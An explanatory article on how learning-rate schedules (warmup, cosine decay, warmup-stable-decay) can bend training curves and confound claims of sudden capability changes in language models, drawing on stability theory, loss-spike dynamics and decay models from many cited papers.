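# Learning-rate schedules as confounds in detecting sudden capability changes during training

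## What is a learning-rate schedule, and how can it mislead?

A learning-rate schedule is a plan for how the learning rate changes while a neural network trains. The learning rate scales how far each training step moves the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Engineers usually raise it from near zero at the start of a run and lower it again later. Each change alters how the network learns from then on, so curves that researchers plot against training time can bend at those points. Such a bend can look much like the moment when a model acquires a new ability.

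Training proceeds in steps. At each step a language model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program computes the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The program also computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In the simplest case the update at step t is

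w(t + 1) = w(t) − η(t) × g(t)

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Optimizers such as AdamW, a common choice for language models, rescale g first, but η keeps its role. The size of the weights matters too, since a move of a given length changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. The experiments in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore match an "effective" learning rate: the runs have rising, falling or wave-shaped learning rates, weight norms that compensate for the differences, and loss curves that should coincide if the effective rate is what counts.

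The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step, and most later analysis relies on these copies. The Pythia models, an open suite, come with 154 checkpoints per run: one at initialization, one at each power of two up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dated the appearance of several abilities in these models.

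### The common schedules

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives exact formulas for warmup with cosine decay and warmup with linear decay. Here they appear with two other common schedules, where P is the peak rate, W is the number of warmup steps and N is the length of the run.

| Schedule or part | Learning rate at step t |
|---|---|
| Linear warmup, up to step W | P × t / W |
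| Linear decay, from W to step D, ending at rate E | P × (D − t)/(D − W) + E × (t − W)/(D − W) |
| Cosine decay, from W to N, ending at zero | (P/2) × (1 + cos(π × (t − W)/(N − W))) |
| Step decay, by a factor q every k steps | P × q^floor(t/k) |
| Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), with a decay over the last d steps to a fraction r of the peak | warmup to step W; P until step N − d; then P × (1 − (1 − r) × (t − N + d)/d) |

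Step decay is common in image classification. One run in *Learned Step Size Quantization* (2019) started with a learning rate of 0.01 and multiplied it by 0.1 every 20 epochs (passes through the training data), so the rate dropped abruptly four times over 90 epochs. Language-model developers have more recently adopted WSD, because it lets them branch a short decay off one long constant stretch wherever they want a finished model, without starting a new run for each length.

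The example is a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run of 10,000 steps. The learning rate rises to a peak of 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps, stays there until step 8,000, then decays linearly to a tenth of the peak over the last 2,000 steps. The last column gives the cumulative learning rate, the sum of the rates at all steps so far, which is a rough alternative to counting steps.

| Step | Place in the schedule | Learning rate | Cumulative learning rate |
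|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | halfway through warmup | 0.0005 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | end of warmup | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | start of decay | 0.001 | 7.5 |
| 9,000 | halfway through decay | 0.00055 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | end of the run | 0.0001 | 8.6 |

Steps 1,000 and 8,000 are schedule events, points at which the schedule changes course.

Cosine decay has no visible corner after warmup, but it causes a less obvious problem because its rate depends on the planned length of the run. With the same peak and warmup as above, the rate at step 5,000 is about 0.00059 in a 10,000-step cosine run and about 0.00090 in a 20,000-step run. Two checkpoints trained on the same amount of text can therefore have different learning rates. Within a single cosine run, the amount of text grows as the rate falls after warmup, so that run alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

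### What counts as a sudden change

How steep a curve looks depends on the scale of its axes, so a claim that a change is sudden needs numbers. A workable definition requires choosing a measure f, a threshold θ, a window of Δ steps and a factor k. The measure changes suddenly after step t if f(t + Δ) − f(t) is at least θ and at least k times the rise in each neighbouring window. (For a measure that falls, such as loss, f is replaced by −f.) Suppose accuracy at four checkpoints 500 steps apart is 0.21, 0.23, 0.58 and 0.61. With Δ = 500, θ = 0.2 and k = 5, the middle rise of 0.35 qualifies, since the rises before and after it are 0.02 and 0.03. A steady climb of 0.25 per window would meet the threshold but not qualify, because each rise would be no larger than its neighbours.

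Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use a related formula to locate what they call breaks:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximizes (f(t + Δ) − f(t)) − (f(t) − f(t − Δ))

This finds the step where the curve turns upward most sharply. It returns a step for any curve, even one with no jump, so it can date a sudden change only if the threshold has established that there was one.

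Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely a change can be dated. The onset of a change is the step at which the measure passes a stated threshold. Baherwani and colleagues use the step where the correct next token first becomes the model's most probable one, and they estimate it as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before. Where Pythia's checkpoints lie 1,000 steps apart, this estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps either way, and a ten-step jump within that gap looks the same as a 900-step climb.

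The choice of measure can also make smooth improvement look like a jump. In the simplest case, described by Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, an underlying score improves smoothly, but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a pass mark, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers can address this by also looking at a continuous score. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token and still saw an abrupt rise. Chen and colleagues also still found breaks when they used continuous measures, and even when they replaced the step count on the horizontal axis with the norm of the weights.

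### Why "phase transition" claims more

Researchers often call a steep stretch of a training curve a phase transition, and Chen and colleagues state that they use the term interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence". Physicists define the term more strictly. In statistical mechanics, a phase transition is a non-analyticity, a point where a quantity such as the free energy stops being mathematically smooth. Such points exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system, but real systems are finite. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) therefore endorses Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if and only if its infinite limit has the non-analyticity.

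*Emergence* (2025) explains that properties such as density jump in a first-order phase transition, while in a continuous one the order parameter (a magnet's magnetization, for example) grows from zero without a jump. The critical point of a continuous transition is marked by a diverging correlation length and relaxation time, so steepness is not the defining feature of a phase transition. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) cautions that this framework does not extend easily to abrupt changes in dynamical systems, and a training run is a dynamical system.

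Using the term for neural networks therefore means making a claim about a whole family of models. Zhao asks for a sequence of growing models, one fixed measure, and a changeover that narrows with model size s according to a law. The law is roughly F((λ − λc) × s^(1/ν)), where λ is the quantity being varied, λc is its critical value, and ν is an exponent that sets how fast the changeover narrows. A steep curve from one model cannot show this, since a logistic curve can be arbitrarily steep and still be smooth everywhere. Using the word "transition" alone means claiming only that ability or internal structure changed rapidly, whatever the cause.

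### Four explanations of a jump near a schedule event

Suppose a measure changes suddenly within a few hundred steps of the end of warmup or the start of decay. The shift in the schedule may have caused the change, or it may only have affected when it happened, if the change would have come anyway. The timing may also be a coincidence, or the cause may be something else that changed at the same moment, often the training data.

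Quantization error is a well-documented case of a sudden change caused by a schedule event. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al. both concluded in 2024 that this loss grows as models train on more text. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, examined checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The error stayed fairly flat through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then spiked as the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate to 100 billion tokens, with separate decays branching off at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. The error rose sharply in every decay and ended at a comparable level each time. If the amount of text were the main cause, the later branches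 should have ended with clearly higher error than the earlier ones. Catalan-Tatjer et al. call the schedule a "key confounder" of the earlier results, meaning that it changed along with the amount of text and could explain the finding. The amount of text may still matter somewhat, because the error crept up during the constant stretch and, in a 70-million-parameter model, grew with the number of training tokens even under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, though more slowly.

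A schedule that only affects when an ability appears can produce a very similar pattern. In a toy example, an ability appears once the cumulative learning rate reaches 0.5. In the WSD run above, that happens at step 1,000, exactly when warmup ends, so the end of warmup looks like the cause. But it doesn't trigger the ability; the schedule only determines when the cumulative learning rate reaches 0.5. Without warmup, the ability appears at step 500. With warmup doubled to 2,000 steps, it appears around step 1,414, well before warmup ends.

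Actual training is less tidy, but the schedule can still change when a transition happens. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies models that generate token sequences by undoing corruption, and the order in which they learn which tokens can occur and how frequent those tokens are. A 384-step warmup delayed the point at which the model learned which tokens can occur to 186.8 million training tokens, just before it recovered the most frequent token at 191.7 million. A finer ranking by frequency came much later, at 255.6 million. The warmup preserved the order of these transitions but removed most of the gap between the first two. This test used a single random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights).

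More seeds would not necessarily expose this kind of effect. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with three different seeds, and the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. Warmup had ended at step 10,000, so its end is unlikely to be the immediate cause. But all three runs followed the same schedule, so we would expect the drops to occur at similar steps if the schedule had influenced their timing.

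When the onset of an ability varies widely between runs, a few onsets will fall near a schedule event by chance. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes, with only the seed differing between runs of the same size. They found that the same ability emerged at very different steps, and never emerged in some of the small models. Runs of the same size shared a schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain the variation between them, though it could still shift the average onset.

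Researchers can also blame the wrong part of a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues reached different rules for dividing computing power between model size and training data, and Hoffmann's group pointed to learning-rate decay as an important difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that decay had little effect on the rule. Warmup mattered more, because under Kaplan's settings the smaller models reached the point where they used computing power most efficiently before warmup had finished. Some researchers now routinely check for effects of the schedule. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), which studied an early slowdown in the improvement of loss, held the rate constant after warmup in its main runs and repeated them with cosine decay to rule out a confound.

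A schedule change can mask the effect of another change made at the same time, as in the OLMo2 models, an open family of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on trillions of tokens with cosine decay, then switched simultaneously to a short, steep linear decay and to new, higher-quality data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization error rose sharply in that last phase. The OLMo2 curves can't be used to determine how much of the rise came from the decay and how much from the data. Decay is the more likely cause only because the 160-million-parameter model, which was trained on the same dataset throughout, showed the same spike.

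### A real change and its cause

A change in a model can be real even when the learning-rate schedule caused it and determined its timing. In the quantization experiments, the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature around the current weights) surged whenever the learning rate decayed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues hypothesize that this is why small disturbances to the weights then do more harm, but the greater fragility itself was measured in the finished model.

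The effect also appears outside quantization. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the final decay in 60-million-parameter models, then trained each model further on computer code and measured how much earlier learning it lost. Shorter decays consistently led to less forgetting for the same progress on code. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of the run, worked best, although a 20% decay gave the lowest loss before the extra training. Because the effect persists after the original run ends, it is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the training curve.

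Zhao's pass mark, by contrast, produces a jump with no sudden change in the model and no schedule event nearby. For some changes, only the timing or only the change inside the model is hard to explain. The quick drop in loss at the end of a WSD run comes whenever the decay comes, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw in each of their branches, so its timing is clear, but what it reflects inside the model is harder to explain. The induction-head transition is the abrupt formation, early in training, of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The new heads are a real change in the model, but it is uncertain what determined when they formed.

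A model that has gained a dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, needs safeguards whether or not a falling learning rate brought the ability on. The cause matters for forecasting. In tests on models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills pass fixed thresholds in a fairly consistent order, and it proposes using that order to monitor whether a model is developing abilities earlier or later than expected. But the order alone is not enough to predict when an ability will appear. A team that lengthens its warmup may see an ability arrive late and conclude that the new model is less capable. A team that changes its learning-rate schedule but expects abilities to appear at the same points as in an old run may test for them at the wrong time.

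## Why can training curves bend during and after warmup?

Warmup can bend a training curve in two ways. While the learning rate is low, each step moves the weights only a little, so progress per step increases as the rate rises and stops increasing when warmup ends. The rising rate can also make training briefly unstable, which makes the loss spike and tends to leave the model in a region where the loss surface is flatter.

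### The cumulative learning rate as a clock

Under linear warmup of W steps to a peak rate η, the learning rate at step t is ηt/W. Adding up the rates gives the cumulative learning rate S:

S(t) ≈ η × t²/(2W) up to step W

S(t) ≈ η × (t − W/2) after step W

The full warmup therefore adds as much to S as W/2 steps at the peak rate, so the run stays W/2 steps behind a run without warmup afterward.

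A score that grows in proportion to S follows a parabola during warmup and a straight line afterwards. Its slope increases steadily until step W and then stays constant, with no jump. No stretch of this curve meets the earlier definition of a sudden change, because the next stretch always rises at least as fast.

Warmup has a larger effect on when a truly abrupt ability appears. The table extends the earlier toy example to five warmup lengths. The peak learning rate is still 0.001, but the ability now appears when the cumulative learning rate reaches 0.8.

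| Warmup steps | Cumulative rate at end of warmup | Onset of the ability | Position of the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | step 800 | – |
| 200 | 0.1 | step 900 | 700 steps after warmup |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | step 1,300 | 300 steps after warmup |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | step 1,600 | at the end of warmup |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | about step 1,789 | 211 steps before the end of warmup |

As before, the end of warmup doesn't cause the ability to appear, even where the two coincide. When warmup is shorter than 1,600 steps, each extra step of warmup delays the ability by half a step. For longer warmups, the step at which the ability appears grows with the square root of the warmup length.

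A low learning rate also makes a change look more gradual. A transition that takes 0.05 units of cumulative learning rate lasts 50 steps at the peak rate, but about 171 steps if it starts at step 500 of a 2,000-step warmup.

### When the clock is wrong

The cumulative learning rate is a good measure of training progress only if runs with different schedules follow the same path through weight space at different speeds. This is roughly true when the steps are small, but can be badly wrong when they are larger. For example, on a parabola with curvature 1,000, one step at a rate of 0.001 lands exactly on the minimum. Two steps at 0.0005 add the same amount to the cumulative rate but leave a quarter of the original distance to the minimum.

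Noise is another complication. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, and a higher learning rate lets more of that randomness into the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, worked this out for a simplified regression problem. They use the accumulated step size as an "intrinsic time", and their loss formula has roughly this form:

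loss ≈ irreducible error + error due to limited model size + (1 + S)^(−s) + accumulated noise

The exponent s is larger for easier tasks. The third term depends on the schedule only through S, but the noise term also depends on how high the rate was at each moment and how long ago that moment was, so two runs with the same cumulative rate can have different losses. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that lowering the rate for a while adds less new noise but also leaves less intrinsic time for learning and for forgetting older noise. The formula fitted loss curves from language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

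Measuring training progress by cumulative learning rate leaves out how much text the model has read. If an ability depends on seeing a certain number of distinct examples, token count is the better measure, and warmup may not delay the ability. Comparing cumulative learning rates across runs also requires the same optimizer, the same batch size and similar weight norms. Rerunning training with a different warmup can help show which measure fits a given transition.

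### The stability limit

A learning rate that is too high for the curvature of the loss makes training unstable. In the simplest case the loss is a parabola, L = ½ × h × x², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is h × x, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t + 1) = x(t) − η × h × x(t) = (1 − η × h) × x(t)

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature h must be below 2/η. When h is between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Above 2/η, each step lands farther away. At η = 0.001, the limit is 2,000. With a curvature of 1,900, the distance shrinks by 10% per step. With 2,100, it grows by 10% per step, which multiplies the loss by about 6.7 in ten steps.

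A quadratic surface in many dimensions splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature. The most curved direction becomes unstable first, so the limit applies to the largest curvature, called the sharpness.

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The relevant quantity is then the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after the same rescaling. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive its limit as

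(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and β₁ sets how much each update carries over from earlier ones. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9, the limit is about 38/η.

### How a rising rate produces a loss spike

Warmup lowers the stability limit as it raises the learning rate. For plain gradient descent with a peak rate of 0.001 and 1,000 warmup steps, the limit is 20,000 at step 100, 4,000 at step 500 and 2,000 at step 1,000, where it stops falling. A model with a constant sharpness of 5,000 would cross the limit at step 400. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps would double the crossing step to 800, whereas in the table above, doubling the warmup moved the ability's appearance only from step 1,300 to about 1,789.

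On a true parabola, training would diverge after the crossing. Neural networks often recover, because a large swing along the steepest direction tends to push the weights towards a flatter region. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, describe this with a model that Damian and colleagues had developed for constant learning rates:

x(t + 1) = (1 − η(t) × λ(t)) × x(t)

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + η(t) × (α − β × x(t)²)

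Here λ is the sharpness and x is the displacement along the steepest direction. α is the drift in sharpness without any displacement, and β sets how strongly a large displacement reduces sharpness.

A spike has four stages. First, the learning rate η or the sharpness rises until the sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η. The displacement x then grows exponentially, and the loss rises sharply. Once x² exceeds α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the displacement shrinks and the loss falls. With η = 0.001, α = 0, β = 1,000,000, a starting sharpness of 2,100 and a displacement of 0.1, the displacement grows to 0.149 over seven steps. By then the sharpness is about 1,985, just under the limit of 2,000, and the displacement begins to shrink. If the learning rate is far too high, the sharpness doesn't fall in time and training fails.

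Kalra and Barkeshli observed this sequence in small networks trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. With a 64-step warmup, one network reached the limit within its first ten steps. In networks whose sharpness would have tended to rise without instability, it kept running into the falling limit and stayed close to it for the rest of warmup, with repeated small spikes. Networks whose sharpness would have tended to fall had one or more separate spikes, because after each one the learning rate had to climb well above its previous level before the network reached the limit again. A longer warmup made these separate spikes later and smaller.

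A warmup that is too short can make the whole loss curve hard to read. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warmups of 1% to 5% of the run led to instabilities and noisy loss curves across model widths, while a 10% warmup gave noticeably smoother curves.

With Adam, a spike can affect training long after it has passed. Gradients grow during the spike, and Adam's running estimate of their size stays large for much longer, so the updates stay small. Kalra and Barkeshli found that training then had difficulty leaving regions of high loss. Progress could speed up when the estimate shrinks, which would look on a plot like a sudden improvement at a step where the schedule did not change.

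Loss spikes can also start for reasons other than warmup. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace some spikes to the same running estimate, which can keep shrinking while the gradients grow. This raises the preconditioned curvature past the stability limit even if the loss surface has hardly changed. A spike near the end of warmup is therefore weak evidence that the schedule caused it, unless training was close to the stability limit at that moment.

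### Why warmup helps

Kalra and Barkeshli argue that warmup helps mainly because it lets a network tolerate a higher peak learning rate. They trained image classifiers and small language models with many combinations of peak rate and warmup length. Longer warmup made higher peak rates usable, but at a fixed peak rate it improved the final result only slightly.

An older explanation for why Adam needs warmup is that its early estimates of gradient size are unreliable because they come from too few batches. Kalra and Barkeshli disagree, because they found that the preconditioned sharpness started very high even with large batches. When they initialized Adam's running estimate of the squared gradient with its first value, the initial preconditioned sharpness fell by about two orders of magnitude and training remained stable at higher peak learning rates. They list the small size of their models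 as a limitation.

Later theory gives a reason why the safe learning rate should rise early in training. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature is at most

H₀ + H₁ × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

where H₀ and H₁ are constants. If both were 500, the bound would be 4,500 when the loss is 8 above its minimum and 2,000 when it is 3 above. The stability limit would then permit a rate of about 0.00044 at first and 0.001 later, so a rate that follows the bound rises much as it does in warmup.

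Alimisis and colleagues tested the assumption on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using plain stochastic gradient descent with gradient clipping. Early in training, the estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. In further runs of the 70-million-parameter model at constant learning rates, curvature fell and then began to rise at the same loss value for every learning rate and both initialization methods. Curvature can therefore switch from falling to rising early in training without any warmup, although a warmup that slows the fall in loss would presumably delay the switch.

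*Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assumption to prove that warmup speeds up gradient descent. In some special cases, the gain over a constant or falling rate grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proofs do not cover Adam. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to Muon and Lion, two newer optimizers that limit the size of each update. Its method chooses the warmup length automatically, and matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup on LLaMA-type language models.

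### Slower in some directions, faster in others

Warmup can also improve a run that would have been stable without it. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) explains this with the quadratic model, in which one step multiplies the loss in a direction by (1 − ηh)². At the peak rate, each step leaves 81% of the loss in both a flat direction with ηh = 0.1 and a steep one with ηh = 1.9. The average warmup step (taking the geometric mean) leaves about 90% of the loss in the flat direction, because the steps are shorter. It leaves only about 12% in the steep direction, because lower rates overshoot the minimum less, and a step around the middle of warmup lands almost exactly on it.

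A longer warmup therefore slows progress in the flat directions and removes error from directions near the stability limit. Which effect is larger depends on the peak rate and on how long training continues. Topollai and Choromanska found the same trade-off in Llama-style language models. At high peak rates, a run with a longer warmup could start out worse than one with a shorter warmup and overtake it after both warmups had ended. In runs of 128,000 steps, the best warmups were 30,000 steps for a 60-million-parameter model, 50,000 for 100 million and 40,000 for 350 million. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was often enough.

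The effect persisted in much longer runs. With a peak rate of 0.005, a 100-million-parameter model trained for a million steps ended with a loss of 3.322 after a 1,000-step warmup and 3.303 after a warmup of about 451,000 steps. With a peak rate of 0.0005, the 1,000-step warmup did as well as the length the formula recommended. Warmup can therefore cause two loss curves to cross far from any schedule event.

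Raising the learning rate later in a run can produce the same pattern. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, raised the rate at saved checkpoints of models with 22 and 130 million parameters, using a version of Muon without momentum. The loss could rise at first and still end lower by the end of the schedule. A researcher who looked only at the loss soon after the increase would have misjudged its benefit.

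### Does language-model training run at the limit?

A small rise in the learning rate should not destabilize training if sharpness stays far below the limit. But in 2021 Cohen and colleagues showed that sharpness tends to rise during training to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. Their experiments used the full dataset for every gradient descent step, which is impractical for language models.

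Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-style models trained with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. The preconditioned sharpness dropped with the limit during warmup, then stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant. In such a run, the schedule is therefore enough to make a plot of sharpness bend at the end of warmup.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test so far in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examining over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates. They first cancelled out the negative curvature, because a direction that curves downwards makes the approximation diverge at any learning rate. In one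 example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Many other checkpoints were similarly close to the limit, but with small-batch training, simulations after the early phase stayed stable at every rate tested.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, conclude instead that most language-model training happens at the edge of stability whatever the batch size. Starting from checkpoints of a 150-million-parameter model, they varied both the batch size and the learning rate. They found that at small and medium batch sizes, noise between batches sets the limit, which a test that changes only the learning rate can't distinguish from overshooting. The two groups agree about large batches. Their disagreement about smaller ones is partly over what counts as the edge, and they also used different quadratic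 approximations.

Meterez and colleagues also measured how long their quadratic approximation stays accurate. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 8% to 10% of the training budget. From the checkpoint at 10%, where warmup had just ended, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. The stability limit can indicate when a rising learning rate becomes risky, but the quadratic model behind it poorly predicts the shape of the loss curve just after warmup.

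## Why does the loss drop quickly when the learning rate decays?

The loss drops quickly during decay mainly because smaller steps reduce the effect of batch-to-batch noise on the weights. At a high learning rate, this noise keeps the weights jittering around good values. As the rate falls, the jitter shrinks and so does the loss. This would happen even if the model learned nothing new during the decay.

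### Noise on a parabola

The effect already appears on the parabola from the previous section, L = ½ × h × x², once each gradient contains a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ². One step is then

x(t + 1) = (1 − ηh) × x(t) − η × ξ(t)

Let V be the average of x² over many such runs. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

V(t + 1) = (1 − ηh)² × V(t) + η²σ²

The first term shrinks the old displacement, and the second adds new noise. They balance when V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). Since the average loss is ½hV, it stays above the minimum by

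excess loss = ησ²/(2(2 − ηh))

With h and σ² both equal to 1, the excess loss is about 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.0025 at 0.01. The average of x is exactly at the minimum in both cases, so the tenfold drop comes entirely from reduced jitter.

For small steps, the excess loss is close to ησ²/4, which doesn't depend on the curvature h. But curvature determines how long the loss takes to adjust, because the gap to the new balance shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηh)² per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap halves about every 34 steps if h is 1 and about every 3,500 steps if h is 0.01, so the quick part of a drop comes from the high-curvature directions.

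### How the speed of decay shapes the drop

The next table follows the same parabola after training has settled at a rate of 0.1, where the excess loss is 0.026.

| Decay | Excess loss after 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut to 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0057 | 0.0029 |
| Linear decay to 0.01 over 200 steps | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.0055 |
| Fastest possible decay | 0.0072 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 |

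The last row uses a schedule that *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives for the quadratic case. It sets the rate to 1/(h(k − 1) + 2/η) at step k of the decay, where η is the rate before the decay, so the first step halves the rate. A deeper initial cut lowers the loss more slowly, because smaller steps take longer to bring the weights back to the minimum. A cut straight to zero would freeze the weights and leave the excess loss at 0.026.

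If the decay is slow enough, the loss closely follows the learning rate. The 200-step linear decay is too fast for that at the end, when the excess loss is still more than twice its balance value of 0.0025. If training continued at a constant rate of 0.01, the loss would keep falling for a hundred steps or more. Raising the rate back to 0.1 would restore the jitter much faster, with the gap between the excess loss and its new balance value halving about every three steps.

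### The river-valley account

Unlike the parabola example, where nothing remains to be learned, a language model is still improving when decay begins. Wen and colleagues explain how this improvement combines with the effect of decay under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule by picturing the loss surface as a steep-sided valley with a river sloping gently along the bottom. A high learning rate moves the model quickly down the river but also makes it bounce between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss high. Decay lets the model settle near the river, so the loss drops to reflect the progress it had already made downstream.

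Their simplest example has two variables:

L(x₁, x₂) = ½ × γ × x₁² − x₂

Here x₁ is the position across the valley, γ is the curvature of its sides, and x₂ is the position along the river, which is the line x₁ = 0. The slope along the river is constant, so each step moves x₂ forward by exactly η. After k steps at a constant rate, the average loss is roughly

−ηk + ησ²/(2(2 − ηγ))

Suppose γ is 1 and the noise across the valley has a standard deviation of 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, noise adds 263 to the loss, while progress along the river lowers it by 0.1 per step. At 0.01, noise adds only 25, but progress lowers the loss by only 0.01 per step. The run at 0.01 has the lower loss for about the first 2,600 steps. By step 10,000, the run at 0.1 has a much lower loss, about −737 compared with −75.

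If the faster run cuts its rate to 0.01, its loss falls by about 236 over the next 200 steps, and movement along the river accounts for only 2 of that. At the old rate, 200 steps would have lowered the loss by 20. The loss therefore falls fastest when the model is making its slowest progress along the river.

Wen and colleagues prove more general versions of this under fairly strong assumptions. They assume that there is a river along which the gradient points in the flattest direction, that all other directions are clearly steeper, and that the river turns slowly. For training with noise, they also assume a straight river, plain stochastic gradient descent, a small learning rate, and Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every steep direction and absent along the river. Progress along the river then depends on the cumulative learning rate, and the noise adds a term to the loss proportional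 to the current rate. While the learning rate is constant, their theorem gives a noise term twice as large as the quadratic calculation does at small rates, but both terms are proportional to the rate. They note that the progress and noise terms match a formula for predicting loss curves from schedules.

To look for a valley in a real model, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between its weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two ends, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. The loss fell smoothly along the line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to the weights at the end of a 5-billion-token decay started from that checkpoint. Both results fit the valley account, but jitter around the bottom of an ordinary bowl would produce much the same curves.

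Wen and colleagues also try to explain which predictions improve. They suggest that uncertain next tokens create the steep directions and nearly certain ones create the flat directions. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the weights that minimize the loss, the total curvature of a city's loss equals 1 − ΣP², where P is the probability of each name. This is 0.095 for a city where 95% of residents share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names.

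They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on sentences about these cities, once with a constant learning rate and once with decay. Decay gave a lower loss overall, but a slightly higher one on the cities with predictable names. Its advantage tended to be larger for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. In this test, the benefit of decay came from better-calibrated guesses about uncertain names. The correlation is moderate and comes from fine-tuning on artificial sentences, so I wouldn't assume the same pattern holds for facts in ordinary pretraining.

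Resuming training at a high rate after a decay gives some evidence that decay does not undo earlier progress. Wen and colleagues tested this in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They decayed the rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens within a single run, returning to the high rate after each of the first two decays. At each point, the loss was at most 0.006 above that of a separate cosine run of the same length.

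### The convex-optimization account

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, get the same drop without assuming a river. Their theory covers convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped ones on which a straight line between two points of the surface never passes below it. They adapt a bound on how far the loss at the last step can be above its value at a chosen reference point, such as the minimum. In outline, the bound is

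D²/(2S) + a penalty for noisy or oversized steps

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the reference point and S is the cumulative learning rate. The penalty depends on the learning rates and on the sizes of the gradients, and large steps shortly before the end are especially costly.

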